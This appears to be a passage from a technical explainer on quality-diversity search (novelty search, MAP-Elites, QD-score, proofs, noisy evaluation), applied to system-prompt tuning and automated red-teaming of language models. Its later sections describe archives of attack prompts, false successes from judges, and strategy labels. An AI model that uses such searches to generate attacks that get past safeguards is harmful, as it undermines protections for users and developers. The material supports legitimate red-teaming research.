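For 100 bits, a gap of 14 and a stepping stone halfway across, this reduces the number of steps from $10^{28}$ to $10^{16}$, ignoring constants. Both numbers are too large to be practical, but the reason for the reduction is general. One jump of 14 bits becomes two jumps of seven, and the extra factor of $n$ accounts for the wait until the program draws the stepping stone from the archive.

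Ren and colleagues also tested reuse on four standard practical problems, including the knapsack and travelling salesman problems with several objectives, and report that it generally helps there too. None of these problems has noisy scores. In a prompt search, reuse would also use evaluations on candidates that entered the archive through a lucky score, so the gain may be smaller.

A search can reuse only the candidates its archive has kept. The stepping stones survive because Ren and colleagues made them Pareto-optimal. If an archive keeps only undominated candidates and holds the company's prompt B, the search would never use prompt D as a parent, because B dominates D.

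## Archives that keep the best candidate of each kind

An archive can keep prompt D, even though prompt B dominates it, if the program compares D only with prompts that behave similarly. The program needs a descriptor of behavior to do this, because candidates with very different scores can still behave alike, as A, B and C do.

### The deceptive maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, and scored each network by how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. Their hard maze is *deceptive* because dead ends lead towards the goal, so the search has to go through networks that score much lower before it finds the real route. A search that favoured high scores solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 4 of 40 for a search that assigned scores at random.

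They then ran the same search with a different reward, an approach they call *novelty search*. The descriptor was the robot's final position, and a candidate earned more the further it ended from where others had ended:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$ in behaviour, drawn from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. Once many robots have ended in the same dead end, another robot that ends there gets a low novelty score, so the search favours robots that end elsewhere. The program used the position of the goal only to check whether a robot had reached it. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average.

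In one variant, Lehman and Stanley tested whether diversity of scores can replace diversity of behaviours. They used the score as the descriptor, so the search rewarded unusual scores instead of unusual positions. This variant solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. It treated all robots at the same distance from the goal as identical, even if one was stuck in a dead end and another was partway along the correct route. Adding more objectives would distinguish more candidates, but only where their differences in behaviour affect a score.

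Novelty search works less well when there are endless ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from a maze, robots could count as novel just by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs, and score-based search in 2. Harder mazes also reduce novelty search's success rate. In the most difficult maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and score-based search in none, while a method that rewards deviations from predicted behaviour succeeded in 67. Such mazes remain a standard test, for instance in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026).

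Novelty search also doesn't improve a behaviour it has already found. It may find a controller that reaches each spot in a room, but it doesn't select for controllers that get there faster.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, combine variety with quality. The designer chooses one quality score and a few descriptor features, and divides the range of each feature into bins. Each combination of bins is a cell. The program then does the following:

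1. Create some random candidates and put each one in its cell. If several belong to the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its elite.
3. Measure the quality and descriptor of the copy.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, or the copy scores higher than the elite there, store the copy. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

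Suppose the company describes each prompt by how often the assistant asks what the user intends before deciding on a doubtful request, and by how long the assistant's replies are. Dividing each feature into three bins gives nine cells. Quality is the average of helpfulness and refusal, so B scores 0.80 and D scores 0.725. A and C fall into the same cell as B but score lower, so B has already displaced them. The map also contains a fifth prompt, E.

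| | Short replies | Medium replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely asks | empty | B: 0.80 | empty |
| Sometimes asks | E: 0.70 | empty | empty |
| Usually asks | empty | D: 0.725 | empty |

Three new prompts arrive:

| New prompt | Its cell | Quality | Elite in that cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Rarely asks, long replies | 0.58 | none | F enters |
| G | Usually asks, medium replies | 0.76 | D: 0.725 | G replaces D |
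| H | Rarely asks, medium replies | 0.79 | B: 0.80 | H is out |

F is the worst of the six prompts, but the program keeps it because it compares F only with prompts in the same cell. The program discards H, even though H is better than every elite except B. A search that kept the four highest-quality prompts would have kept H and deleted F.

F may turn out to be useful as a parent. Suppose it makes the assistant give long but generic explanations for its refusals. The program is as likely to pick F as a parent as any other elite, and one of F's offspring, K, also makes the assistant ask what the user intends. The explanations now fit the request, and K enters the empty cell for prompts that usually make the assistant ask and reply at length. Its quality of 0.84 is the highest in the map. To produce K directly from B, a mutation would have had to introduce both habits at once.

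Mouret and Clune call it *goal switching* when a candidate from one cell leads to progress in another. They cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search for each cell did.

If scores are exact, this archive can't deteriorate as the bounded archives in the previous section can, because a filled cell never becomes empty and its elite changes only when a better candidate arrives. But each cell keeps only one candidate, so the map lost the trade-offs that A and C offer. Methods that store a Pareto front for each kind of behaviour avoid this loss.

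A grid reserves a cell for each kind of candidate that the designer has declared, but some cells may stay empty. Mouret and Clune explain that some combinations may be impossible, such as a certain height and weight for a robot, and that the search may fail to find a candidate even where one exists. The grid also does not reserve room for kinds that nobody declared. If one prompt makes the assistant polite and another makes it rude, but they match on question frequency and reply length, they share a cell and only the higher-scoring one is kept.

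The method is popular well beyond robotics because it is simple. Its recent uses include Google's mathematical discovery system AlphaEvolve and the search for adversarial prompts for Meta's Llama 3, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computing laboratory LORIA.

### Coverage and QD-score

Let $C$ be the set of cells, $F$ the set of filled cells and $q(c)$ the quality of the elite in cell $c$. The two usual measures of a map are

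$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|F|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{QD-score}=\sum_{c\in F} q(c).$$

The company's map changes as follows:

| After | Coverage | QD-score | Average quality of elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3/9 | 2.225 | 0.74 |
| F enters | 4/9 | 2.805 | 0.70 |
| G replaces D | 4/9 | 2.840 | 0.71 |
| H arrives | 4/9 | 2.840 | 0.71 |
| K enters | 5/9 | 3.680 | 0.74 |

F raises the QD-score even though it lowers the average quality. Ten elites of quality 0.4 have the same QD-score as five of quality 0.8, so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether a map is broad or good. *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (Samuelsen and Glette, 2018) therefore reports coverage and average quality separately, and compares algorithms by Pareto dominance on the two.

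QD-score also requires quality to be non-negative, since otherwise filling a cell can lower the total. This happened in an image-generation test in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). One variant of MAP-Elites filled 6.8% of the cells and had a QD-score of about −14,900, while a rival that filled only 0.4% had a better score, about −590.

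A more basic objection is that both measures depend on the chosen grid and don't show whether its variety is useful. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) make this point in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* and propose testing a finished archive on tasks that were not used in the search. They block openings in a maze until only one route to the goal remains, check whether any stored controller can follow it, and repeat this for 16 different routes. They also remove a leg from a six-legged robot and look for a stored gait that still works. Such tests show whether the archive serves its purpose only if the designer can anticipate what that purpose will require.

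### Choosing descriptors and resolution

With ten bins for each of $d$ features, a grid has $10^d$ cells, so two features give 100 cells and six give a million. A run of 20,000 evaluations can fill at most 2% of a million cells. Nearly every new candidate would land in an empty cell and be kept regardless of quality, so the search would collect candidates without improving them. Vassiliades and colleagues note that this loss of selection pressure occurs even if memory is plentiful, and that researchers had used MAP-Elites only with two to six features.

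Samuelsen and Glette measured the effect of map resolution on four simulated walking robots, with turning rate and forward speed as descriptors and 20,000 evaluations per run. Maps of 5 × 5 cells generally did better than 7 × 7 maps, which did better than 9 × 9 maps. In random pairs of runs, the 5 × 5 map beat the 9 × 9 map on coverage and average quality together 26 percentage points more often than the reverse. Part of this advantage comes from how coverage is measured, because the same set of gaits fills a larger share of a coarser grid.

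Which differences a descriptor ignores matters more than how many it records. Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptors in their hard maze. They laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. Novelty search still solved the maze even when the grid had only four squares. With 16 squares, the worst case, it took about three times as many evaluations as with exact positions. They also tried recording the robot's position 200 times during each trial, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers, and saw no significant loss of performance.

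The coarse squares did little harm because they merged robots that ended close together. Using the score as the descriptor did far more damage because it merged robots in separate corridors. For prompts, this suggests that a descriptor can safely ignore differences that one mutation could easily recreate, but should record differences in approach that take many steps to develop. A descriptor of 400 numbers worked for novelty search, which needs only distances between descriptors, but it would not work for a grid, which would have $2^{400}$ cells with just two bins per number.

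### Avoiding a fixed grid

Vassiliades and colleagues let the designer fix the number of cells, however many features there are. Before the search starts, their program scatters many random points over the space of possible descriptors and picks $k$ random centres. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres are well spread. Each centre then defines a *Voronoi cell*, the region of behaviours closer to it than to any other centre. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary MAP-Elites.

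This keeps memory and selection pressure under control, but the cells become very large when there are many features. Separating high from low values on each of 14 features takes $2^{14}=16{,}384$ cells, so with only ten thousand, very different candidates may have to compete for the same cell.

Other methods use learned descriptors. The designer gives a program recordings of how candidates behave, and the program learns to summarise each recording in a few numbers. The designer doesn't have to name features, which helps when nobody knows which ones matter. But a summary that captures most of the variation in the recordings may leave out the difference the designer cares about. If the program updates the summary during the run, it also has to sort the archive again.

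*Dominated novelty search*, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no cells at all. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) describe the rule in *From Admission to Retention*. For each candidate $i$, the program finds $N_i$, the $k$ candidates closest in behaviour among those of equal or higher quality, and computes the average distance to them:

$$\tilde f_i=\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert d_i-d_j\rVert$$

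Here $d_i$ is the descriptor of candidate $i$. A candidate's value is infinite if no other candidate is at least as good. The program ranks the old archive and the new offspring together by this value and keeps as many of the top candidates as the archive can hold.

Suppose the company has room for two prompts, sets $k=1$, and uses only the share of doubtful requests on which the assistant asks a question.

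| Prompt | Share of requests with a question | Quality | Distance to nearest prompt at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 | infinite |
| H | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.70 |

The program keeps B and D. It drops H, even though H has higher quality than D, because B does almost the same thing as H and does it better. The designer doesn't have to define bins or boundaries, but the archive no longer reserves a place for each kind of behaviour, as a grid does. Calamita and colleagues point out that every update re-ranks the whole pool, so newcomers anywhere in the space of behaviours can displace a candidate.

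In tests on a simulated walking robot, mildly favouring high-quality parents made no difference compared with choosing parents uniformly at random. Favouring them strongly cut the QD-score by 44% in an archive of 1,024 candidates and by 64% in one of 4,096. The quality of the best candidate hardly changed, but coverage fell by about half in the larger archive.

### Running-time proofs

Theory supports the idea that weak candidates in other cells help, at least for suitable descriptors. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) studies MAP-Elites on strings of $n$ bits, with one cell for each possible number of ones. It proves that MAP-Elites fills all $n+1$ cells in an expected $O(n^2\log n)$ evaluations, whatever the quality score is.

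To prove the bound, suppose the filled cell with the fewest ones has $i$ of them. The program picks that cell's elite with probability at least $1/(n+1)$. If mutation flips each bit with probability $1/n$, it then flips exactly one of the ones and no other bit with probability at least $i/(en)$. The new candidate enters the next cell because that cell is empty. The expected wait is therefore at most $en(n+1)/i$ evaluations, and summing this over all $i$ gives the bound. The same argument applies to filling the cells with more ones.

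This removes the difficulty of Jump, the earlier test problem in which low-scoring strings separate the search from the optimum. The strings in the gap have their own cells, so their low scores don't matter. For 100 bits and a gap of four, ignoring constants, the bound is about 46,000 evaluations, compared with 100 million for mutation in an ordinary search. But the descriptor happens to count exactly what Jump depends on, and Bossek and Sudholt warn that the proof no longer holds if zero and one swap meanings at some positions.

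Coarser cells can make the search much slower. With $k$ values per cell, where $k\ge 2$, and each bit flipping with probability $p$, the bound becomes

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{k}\,4^k p^k}\right).$$

For 99 bits and $p=1/99$, the bound is about 45,000 evaluations with one value per cell and about 410 million with five, again ignoring constants. The bound is tight for OneMax, where quality is the number of ones. The elite of the cell for five to nine ones soon has nine. A mutation then has to remove five ones at once to reach the cell for zero to four, because candidates with five to eight ones have lower quality than the elite and are discarded.

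Coarse cells can discard useful intermediate candidates, while fine cells weaken selection. Samuelsen and Glette may have seen only weakened selection because their mutations changed some or all of a robot's numerical parameters and could cross a wide cell in one step. They found that larger mutations raised coverage. A designer whose mutator makes small edits probably needs finer cells than one whose mutator rewrites whole prompts.

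Filling a cell is also much easier than finding the best candidate for it. The cell for strings that are half ones contains exponentially many candidates, and the quality score may not guide the search toward the best one. Bossek and Sudholt therefore note that finding the best candidate for every cell can take exponential time.

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, asked whether a map helps even if the user wants only one good solution. Their first problem is to choose at most $k$ of $n$ items so as to maximise a value $f$. Adding an item never lowers the value, and typically adds less the more items there already are. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 measures how closely $f$ follows this rule of diminishing returns, with 1 for exact agreement. MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of items, and Qian and colleagues proved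 that it finds a set $x$ of $k$ items with

$$f(x)\ge(1-e^{-\gamma})\,\mathrm{OPT}$$

in an expected $O(n^2(\log n+k))$ evaluations, where OPT is the best possible value. For $\gamma=1$, this guarantees about 63% of the best value. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio.

The search first reaches the empty set, as in the argument above, and then builds up a good set one item at a time. For any set with fewer than $k$ items, adding some single item closes at least a fraction $\gamma/k$ of the gap to OPT. The program takes at most $en(n+1)$ evaluations in expectation to pick that set and add only that item. The larger set belongs to the next cell and is stored there unless the cell already holds a set at least as good. After $k$ such steps, the remaining gap is at most a fraction $(1-\gamma/k)^k\le e^{-\gamma}$ of OPT.

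The comparison algorithm, the $(\mu+1)$-EA, uses the same mutation and has room for the same number of candidates, but each new candidate competes with the whole population and replaces the worst member if it is better. This search can get stuck on a problem that Qian and colleagues took from Friedrich and colleagues. In a version with 300 points, 105 belong to a small group and 195 to a large one, and each point is connected to every point in the other group. The task is to choose 105 points that touch as many connections as possible.

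The small group touches all 20,475 connections, while 105 points from the large group touch only 11,025. Swapping $i$ of these points for points from the small group changes the total by $i(i-15)$. The total falls with fewer than 15 swaps and is unchanged with exactly 15, so a single mutation has to swap at least 16 points to improve it. MAP-Elites can instead build a good set from smaller ones.

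Qian and colleagues proved that the $(\mu+1)$-EA needs at least exponential expected time on such problems to do better than this trap, whose value is slightly more than half the optimum. But the proof relies on an extremely unlikely start in which the whole population consists of trapped candidates. Escaping from that start takes so long that it makes the average exponential, so the theorem doesn't show that a typical run gets stuck. Its main contribution is the guarantee for MAP-Elites.

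They found a similar result for set cover, where the task is to cover $m$ elements with a collection of sets of minimum total weight. MAP-Elites with one cell for each number of covered elements finds a solution within a factor of $\ln m+1$ of the minimum in polynomial expected time. On some instances, the $(\mu+1)$-EA needs exponential expected time to get below a factor of $2^{m+1}/m$. For 20 elements, these factors are about 4 and 105,000.

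These results don't show that a map beats search over several objectives. Bossek and Sudholt point out that GSEMO, a simple multi-objective algorithm, achieves the same guarantee for diminishing returns if the number of items is treated as a second objective. In these problems, a well-chosen descriptor helps the search in much the same way as a well-chosen extra objective.

### Behaviours as objectives

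If a descriptor can act as an objective, a designer might not need a special archive for behaviour. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) tested this in a maze by splitting the reward according to the area where the robot earned it, then using lexicase selection, which filters candidates by one objective at a time in random order. With 16 or 64 areas, this method outperformed MAP-Elites. It has no explicit rule for diversity, but the division into areas still determines which differences in position affect selection.

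In February 2026, Lin and colleagues turned the whole quality-diversity problem into a multi-objective one. They spread a large number of target behaviours $b_1,\dots,b_M$, for example 10,000, over the space of descriptors. Each target becomes an objective. In a form where higher is better, a candidate $x$ with quality $f(x)$ and descriptor $b(x)$ scores

$$v_m(x)=f(x)\,e^{-\lVert b_m-b(x)\rVert^2/w^2}$$

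on target $m$, where the designer chooses the width $w$. A candidate does well on a target if it is good and behaves almost as the target specifies.

Prompts B and D from earlier have question shares of 0.05 and 0.80. With $w=0.5$ and a target share of 0.80, D scores 0.725 and B scores 0.08. B dominated D when the only objectives were helpfulness and refusal, but it no longer does, because D scores higher on this new objective.

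No single candidate can serve all 10,000 targets, and storing one for each would be expensive. Lin and colleagues therefore look for a small set of $K$ candidates and count, for each target, only the best score in the set. One version maximises the total,

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_{x\in X_K} v_m(x),$$

where $X_K$ is the set. Another concentrates on the target that the set serves worst. The designer can choose how many candidates to keep without dividing behaviour into that many cells. For the total, Lin and colleagues prove that adding a candidate never makes the set worse, that each addition helps less the larger the set already is, and that every member of an optimal set is Pareto-optimal for the $M$ objectives. These are properties of the formula and of its optimal sets, and they do not guarantee that a search will find such a set.

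The results are mixed. On a task that builds pictures out of circles, the best new method had a QD-score of 5,678, against 5,086 for SQUAD, a recent method that also works without a grid. SQUAD scored higher on a measure that weights the variety of the set by its average quality, 457 to 320. On an image-generation task with two descriptors, SQUAD covered 32%, against 12.5% for the best new method. With seven descriptors, the new methods had the highest QD-scores but were far behind SQUAD on quality-weighted variety. Lin and colleagues say they wanted to establish a workable alternative, not to beat every existing method.

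Their search also needs gradients, which show how a small change to a candidate would alter its quality and its descriptor. It can calculate these for the images in their tests. Searches that reword prompts, edit programs or use scores from a judge that the designer can only query have no such gradients, so they still need a map or another archive that uses only scores and descriptors.

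## Measuring variety when scores are noisy

A MAP-Elites archive replaces an elite only with a candidate that scores higher, so it keeps candidates whose scores are too high by mistake and can appear to hold many strong candidates when it holds few. Errors in the descriptor labels or a poor measure of variety can make the candidates look more varied than they are.

### How lucky scores accumulate

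Suppose a judge wrongly reports success for 5% of harmless candidates, meaning attack prompts that draw a safe response from the target. If a cell receives $n$ harmless candidates and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1-0.95^n.$$

If each harmless candidate has an independent 5% chance of being scored as a success, the chance that a cell has at least one false success is about 64% after 20 candidates and more than 99% after 100. An archive of 100 cells that each receive 20 harmless candidates would show about 64 cells with a success, although no attack works and only 5% of the 2,000 candidates would be scored as successes.

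A false success also keeps out real ones. If the judge answers only yes or no, no later candidate can score higher than the false elite, so the program rejects prompts that do work. Meanwhile, the mutator keeps using the false elite as a parent.

Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose a model would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly with any of 16 system prompts, and the program tests each prompt on 16 questions. Each score has a standard error of 11.5 percentage points. The largest of 16 independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.77 standard errors, so the highest score is too high by about 20 points on average. With 256 questions per prompt, the overstatement falls to about 5 points.

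Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops kept only one instruction at a time, whereas candidates in an archive compete separately within each cell. But Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a prompt optimiser that keeps a pool of candidates. On a question-classification task with 16 validation questions, GEPA's measured gain was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2.

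### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to test candidates more than once. The table compares four rules for a cell that receives 20 harmless candidates. The last column shows how often each rule accepts a real but unreliable attack, which a single test detects 60% of the time.

| Rule for accepting a success | Tests for 20 harmless candidates | Chance of a false success in the cell | Chance of accepting the real attack |
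|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20 | 64% | 60% |
| Re-test apparent successes once; both tests must succeed | about 21 | 4.9% | 36% |
| Re-test up to twice; all three must succeed | about 21 | 0.25% | 22% |
| Test everything three times; the majority decides | 60 | 13.5% | 65% |

Re-testing only the apparent successes adds few tests because most harmless candidates fail the first one. It adds more when many attacks work, and it rejects more of the unreliable attacks. Re-testing requires the errors in repeated tests to be independent. If a judge always mis-scores responses containing a certain phrase, testing the same response again gives the same wrong score.

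*Fixed sampling* tests every new candidate the same number of times and uses the average. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) calls it the most widely used way to handle noise. With 32 tests per candidate, a budget of 1,024 evaluations per generation covers only 32 new candidates.

Another option is to admit candidates after one test and re-test the elites later. *Archive-sampling* re-tests everything in the archive once per generation and averages the results. An archive with 1,024 cells and two candidates per cell therefore needs 2,048 tests per generation before the search tries anything new. Extract-ME, the method in *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025), limits re-tests to a quarter of its evaluations. Out of 128 evaluations, 96 go to new candidates and 32 to stored ones. It also keeps up to eight candidates per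 cell, so that a runner-up can replace the elite if the elite turns out to be worse than it first looked.

*Deep-Grid* does not re-test candidates. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, store many similar candidates in each cell and use them together to estimate how good that kind of candidate is. Any newcomer can replace a stored candidate, even one with a higher score, so a candidate that scored well by luck doesn't stay forever, but a truly excellent one may also be lost.

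A program can compare a new candidate directly with the elite, as Rainbow Teaming's judge does, instead of scoring each separately. For system prompts, it helps to test both on the same questions, because then only the questions on which their results differ add noise to the comparison. Suppose both prompts are 70% accurate and their results differ on 10% of questions. With 16 shared questions, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, compared with about 16 points if each prompt is tested on a separate set of 16.

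A judge that compares two texts may favour one position. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. It chose the second set 87% of the time, even when they swapped the sets at random. Asking in both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of judgements.

A program can also ignore small differences in score. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains an attack generator on pairs of prompts and leaves out pairs whose scores are too close. The equivalent in an archive is to replace an elite only if the new candidate scores clearly higher, but this also rejects small real improvements. Hu and Tang found that, over whole runs, none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested beat simply keeping whichever candidate scored better. With 16 questions,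 requiring a statistically significant improvement lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on the classification task.

A final check by an independent judge needs only one extra judgement per elite. If that judge also has a 5% false-success rate and its errors are independent of the first judge's, about three of the 64 false successes in the earlier example would remain. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) use a language model with generated checklists to score attacks during training, but use separate detectors for the final test on goals that the attack generator did not see in training.

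Two judges can still share a weakness. Kwon and colleagues report that toxicity classifiers may give gibberish a score of 0.2 to 0.3, enough for a search to drift towards it, so the researchers give no reward to prompts that contain very improbable words. A final judge also can't recover real successes that the archive rejected earlier, which is another reason to store runners-up.

### A test on simulated robots

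Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, compared seven methods on four simulated tasks, using an arm, a six-legged robot and two other walking robots called Walker and Ant. They added random errors to the scores and descriptors for the arm and the six-legged robot, and started Walker and Ant in a slightly different position in each trial. They gave every method the same number of evaluations per generation, from 256 to 16,384, and ran each method ten times at each budget.

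To find out what the archives really contained, they re-tested every elite 512 times. They used each elite's median score and descriptor to place it in an empty grid, then calculated the QD-score of this *corrected archive*. The re-tests didn't count towards the search budget because they only measured the result.

On Walker, MAP-Elites had a lower corrected QD-score than a method that only generated random controllers and put them in a grid. MAP-Elites keeps altering its elites, so it tests many similar controllers until one has a lucky trial.

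Fixed sampling did not reliably help, and with 256 evaluations per generation it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suggest that it rejects early gaits that work only occasionally but could lead to reliable ones. Deep-Grid had the best results on three of the four tasks. On Ant, the hardest task, it did much worse than archive-sampling and a related method that also re-tests the archive.

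In the 2025 comparison, Extract-ME matched the best method on each task and beat all the others on Ant. Flageat and colleagues also added their re-tests to an existing method for training robot controllers, which raised its corrected QD-score on all three tasks they tried without increasing total evaluations. Re-testing some elites is therefore a reasonable first choice, although the evidence comes from robots, not from language models with biased judges.

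### Different measures of variety

Even with perfect scores, there is no single way to measure how varied a set of prompts is. *Self-BLEU* measures word overlap. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts, and *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines self-BLEU as the average when each text in a set $S$ is compared with all the others:

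$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}(s,\,S\setminus\{s\}).$$

A lower value means more variety. Other measures use *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. In the first set, two sentences describe the couple walking the dog, one describes a walk without it, and one describes the dog's enjoyment. In the second set, all four sentences describe the couple walking the dog in different words, with two set in the morning and two in the evening.

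The table also includes counts and entropies for the sentences labelled by idea and, separately, by time of day, with "not stated" as a possible time. In every row, a higher value means more variety.

| Measure | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| One minus self-BLEU | 0.486 | 0.593 |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 2.689 | 1.916 |
| Number of ideas | 3 | 1 |
| Entropy over ideas | 1.04 | 0 |
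| Number of times of day | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy over times of day | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The Vendi score is roughly the number of different items in a set, from 1 if all four sentences are identical to 4 if they have nothing in common. Entropy measures how evenly a set is spread over labels. If a share $p_k$ of the sentences has label $k$, it is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

The paraphrases rank as more varied when measured by word overlap or labels for time of day, but less varied when measured by embeddings or labels for ideas. For red-teaming, the labels should therefore describe differences that matter to a developer, such as which weakness an attack uses.

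Two sets of prompts can have the same mean embedding distance, the average distance over all pairs, but contain very different numbers of ideas. Suppose 20 prompts form two groups of ten identical prompts, with a distance of 0.8 between the groups. Of the 190 pairs, 100 cross between groups, so the mean distance is 0.42. A set of 20 different prompts that are all 0.42 apart has the same mean.

Counting clusters can distinguish these cases, but the result depends on the distance threshold. If prompts less than 0.3 apart are put in the same cluster, the first set has two clusters and the second has 20. With a threshold of 0.5, the first set still has two, but the second has one.

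Coverage counts which cells or labels occur but ignores how often. If 97 of 100 prompts use one strategy and three other strategies occur once each, coverage is the same as if each of the four had 25 prompts, but entropy is 0.17 instead of 1.39. Entropy calculated over the cells of a MAP-Elites archive adds nothing to coverage, because each filled cell contains exactly one elite. It is informative only when calculated from all the candidates the search generates, or from labels other than those that define the cells.

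Zhang and colleagues compared 12 measures of variety with GPT-4o's ratings, which agreed with human choices 80.6% of the time. On pairs of sentence sets written by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU agreed with the ratings 48% of the time, no better than chance. Mean embedding similarity agreed 77% of the time and the best Vendi score 81%.

Self-BLEU failed mainly on bad text. On sensible sentences, it agreed with the ratings 73.5% of the time, slightly more often than mean embedding similarity (72.3%). On nonsensical or shuffled sentences, its agreement fell to 28%, while mean embedding similarity's rose to 81%. This fits the observation in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) that a model that generates random words gets a perfect self-BLEU score. A search that maximised embedding distance could still end up producing nonsense, because the average distance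 was 0.27 for normal sentences and 0.42 for nonsensical ones.

A designer can check a measure before relying on it. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) distinguishes variety of form from variety of content, and proposes testing whether a measure correctly ranks sets whose variety is known in advance. In a red-teaming project, a designer could replace some prompts with paraphrases of others and check that the score falls.

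### Candidates in the wrong cell

An error in a label can do more damage than an error in a score. Flageat and colleagues describe a sensor that mistakes a robot walking on four legs for one walking on three. The four-legged gait is faster, so it replaces the real three-legged gaits in their cell. The archive then appears to contain a gait for a robot with a damaged leg when it doesn't.

The same can happen with prompts. Suppose an archive has ten cells for ten attack strategies, and the search finds one strategy that works much better than the others. The search produces 500 variants of it, and the classifier has a 0.5% chance of assigning each variant to any particular wrong cell. The chance that at least one variant lands in a given wrong cell is $1-0.995^{500}$, or about 92%. That variant will probably outscore any prompt that really uses the cell's strategy. On average, more than nine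 of the ten cells would then contain the same strategy.

An empty cell accepts any candidate that the classifier assigns to it, so the search can find a flaw in the classifier by chance. Flageat and Cully cite a related finding that MAP-Elites favours candidates with erratic behaviour, because such candidates can enter several cells over repeated trials.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, assigns each successful attack to the nearest of seven strategy descriptions, or to "Other" if none is close enough, which avoids forcing unusual attacks into the wrong group. Unlike MAP-Elites, which uses labels to choose which candidates to keep, Tava uses them only to describe the results. Tava rewards the attack generator for success alone, so it gets no direct reward for exploiting errors in the labels.

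A designer should therefore have a second classifier or a person relabel the elites before calculating coverage. This requires only one new label per elite. In the example with ten strategies, correct labels would reduce coverage from more than 90% to 10%. To prevent the loss during the search, the program would also need to check a newcomer's label before it replaces an elite.

### Comparing two searches fairly

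A fair comparison gives both searches the same budget and counts re-tests towards it. Otherwise, a method that tests each candidate eight times gets eight times as many target responses as a method that tests each once. Comparing them at several budgets is also worthwhile. After 1,000 evaluations in Hu and Tang's experiment, GEPA with 256 validation questions had found only three candidates, because each one took so many evaluations to test.

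Each method needs more than one run because the outcome depends partly on chance. In three early runs by Hu and Tang, keep-if-better loops with 16 questions seemed to make instructions worse on one task. Eight new runs did not confirm the loss: the average change was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Samuelsen and Glette ran each combination of settings 12 times in the comparison of map sizes described earlier. The 99% confidence interval for the advantage of their coarsest map over their finest was about 21 to 32 points.

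Prompts written for the same goal are not independent evidence either. Tava calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole goals, each with all eight of its prompts. These intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of goals, while differences between training runs show the effect of chance in training.

Variety should be measured only among candidates that the final judge confirms as successful. If one search produces 500 successful prompts in eight clusters and another produces ten in ten clusters, the second has a higher ratio of clusters to successes, but perhaps only because it found too few attacks to repeat itself. A fair report gives the number of successes, the number of distinct successes and the number of clusters in random samples of equal size. Kwon and colleagues report the number of unique attacks alongside the success rate, and they count 134 unique attacks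 for their method and 17 for an earlier one.

A comparison of two searches should use a measure of variety that neither search optimised. MAP-Elites has an advantage on coverage of its own grid, and a generator trained to increase embedding distance has an advantage on that distance. A different classifier or embedding model gives a more independent comparison, though it may share some of the same errors. Text length can also affect embedding distance, so Tava added a check that compares only pairs of similar length.

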